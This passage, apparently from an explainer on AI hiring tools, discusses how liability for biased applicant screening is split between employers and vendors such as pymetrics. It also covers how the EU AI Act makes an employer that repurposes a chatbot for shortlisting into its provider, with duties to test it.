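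The ruling does not release employers from liability. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study of pymetrics' applications, told Dunham that the hiring firm bears the legal risk, though it "probably depends on the vendor". If courts hold both responsible, the vendor has a reason to obtain decisions about each customer's real applicants, to see whether its test results still hold, and the employer has a reason to obtain the vendor's test results, cut-offs and rejected alternatives. Contracts that let either side withhold this information would leave both defending a system that neither had fully examined.

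The AI Act assigns responsibility according to what each company does with the system. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for shortlisting applicants can become its provider, and so take on the duty to test it. The original developer must then supply documentation, known weaknesses and technical access for testing, under the European Parliament and Council's amendment. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores this prohibition would have to assess the chatbot for bias with only the access an ordinary customer gets.
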